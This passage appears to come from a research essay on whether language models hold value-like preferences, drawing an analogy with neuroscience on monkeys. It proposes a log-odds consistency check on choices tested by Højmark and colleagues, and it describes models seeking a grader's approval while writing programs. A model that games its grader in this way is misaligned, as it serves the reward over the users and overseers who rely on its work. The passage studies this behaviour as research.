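None of these experiments depends on whether o3 feels anything. An experimenter infers Schultz's subjective value from choices, and a language model also makes choices. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly uses "motivations" to mean features inside a model that help determine what it writes, and explicitly makes no claim about felt desires. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) prefers to describe models through "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what a model does, because a vocabulary closer to how training works may help researchers predict and control models.

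A single choice is not enough to establish that a model or a monkey holds a value. Suppose that each party's preference adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the model will choose a style. If the grader's preference adds 2.0 more than users' and users' adds 0.5 more than EU law's, then the grader's should add 2.5 more than EU law's. If the measured difference were 1.0, no set of fixed amounts would fit the model's choices. The six pairs that Højmark and colleagues tested would allow this check, and a model that passed it would have something much like subjective values for the approval of different parties.

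An AI system's acquired values might hold only for one kind of task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, because a model may think about graders when it writes programs but not when it chats. An animal's values also vary, but an experimenter can often trace the change to something like hunger or thirst. In a language model, any detail of the prompt might have a similar effect. If a model's apparent values changed unpredictably from one prompt to the next, they would do little to explain its behavior.
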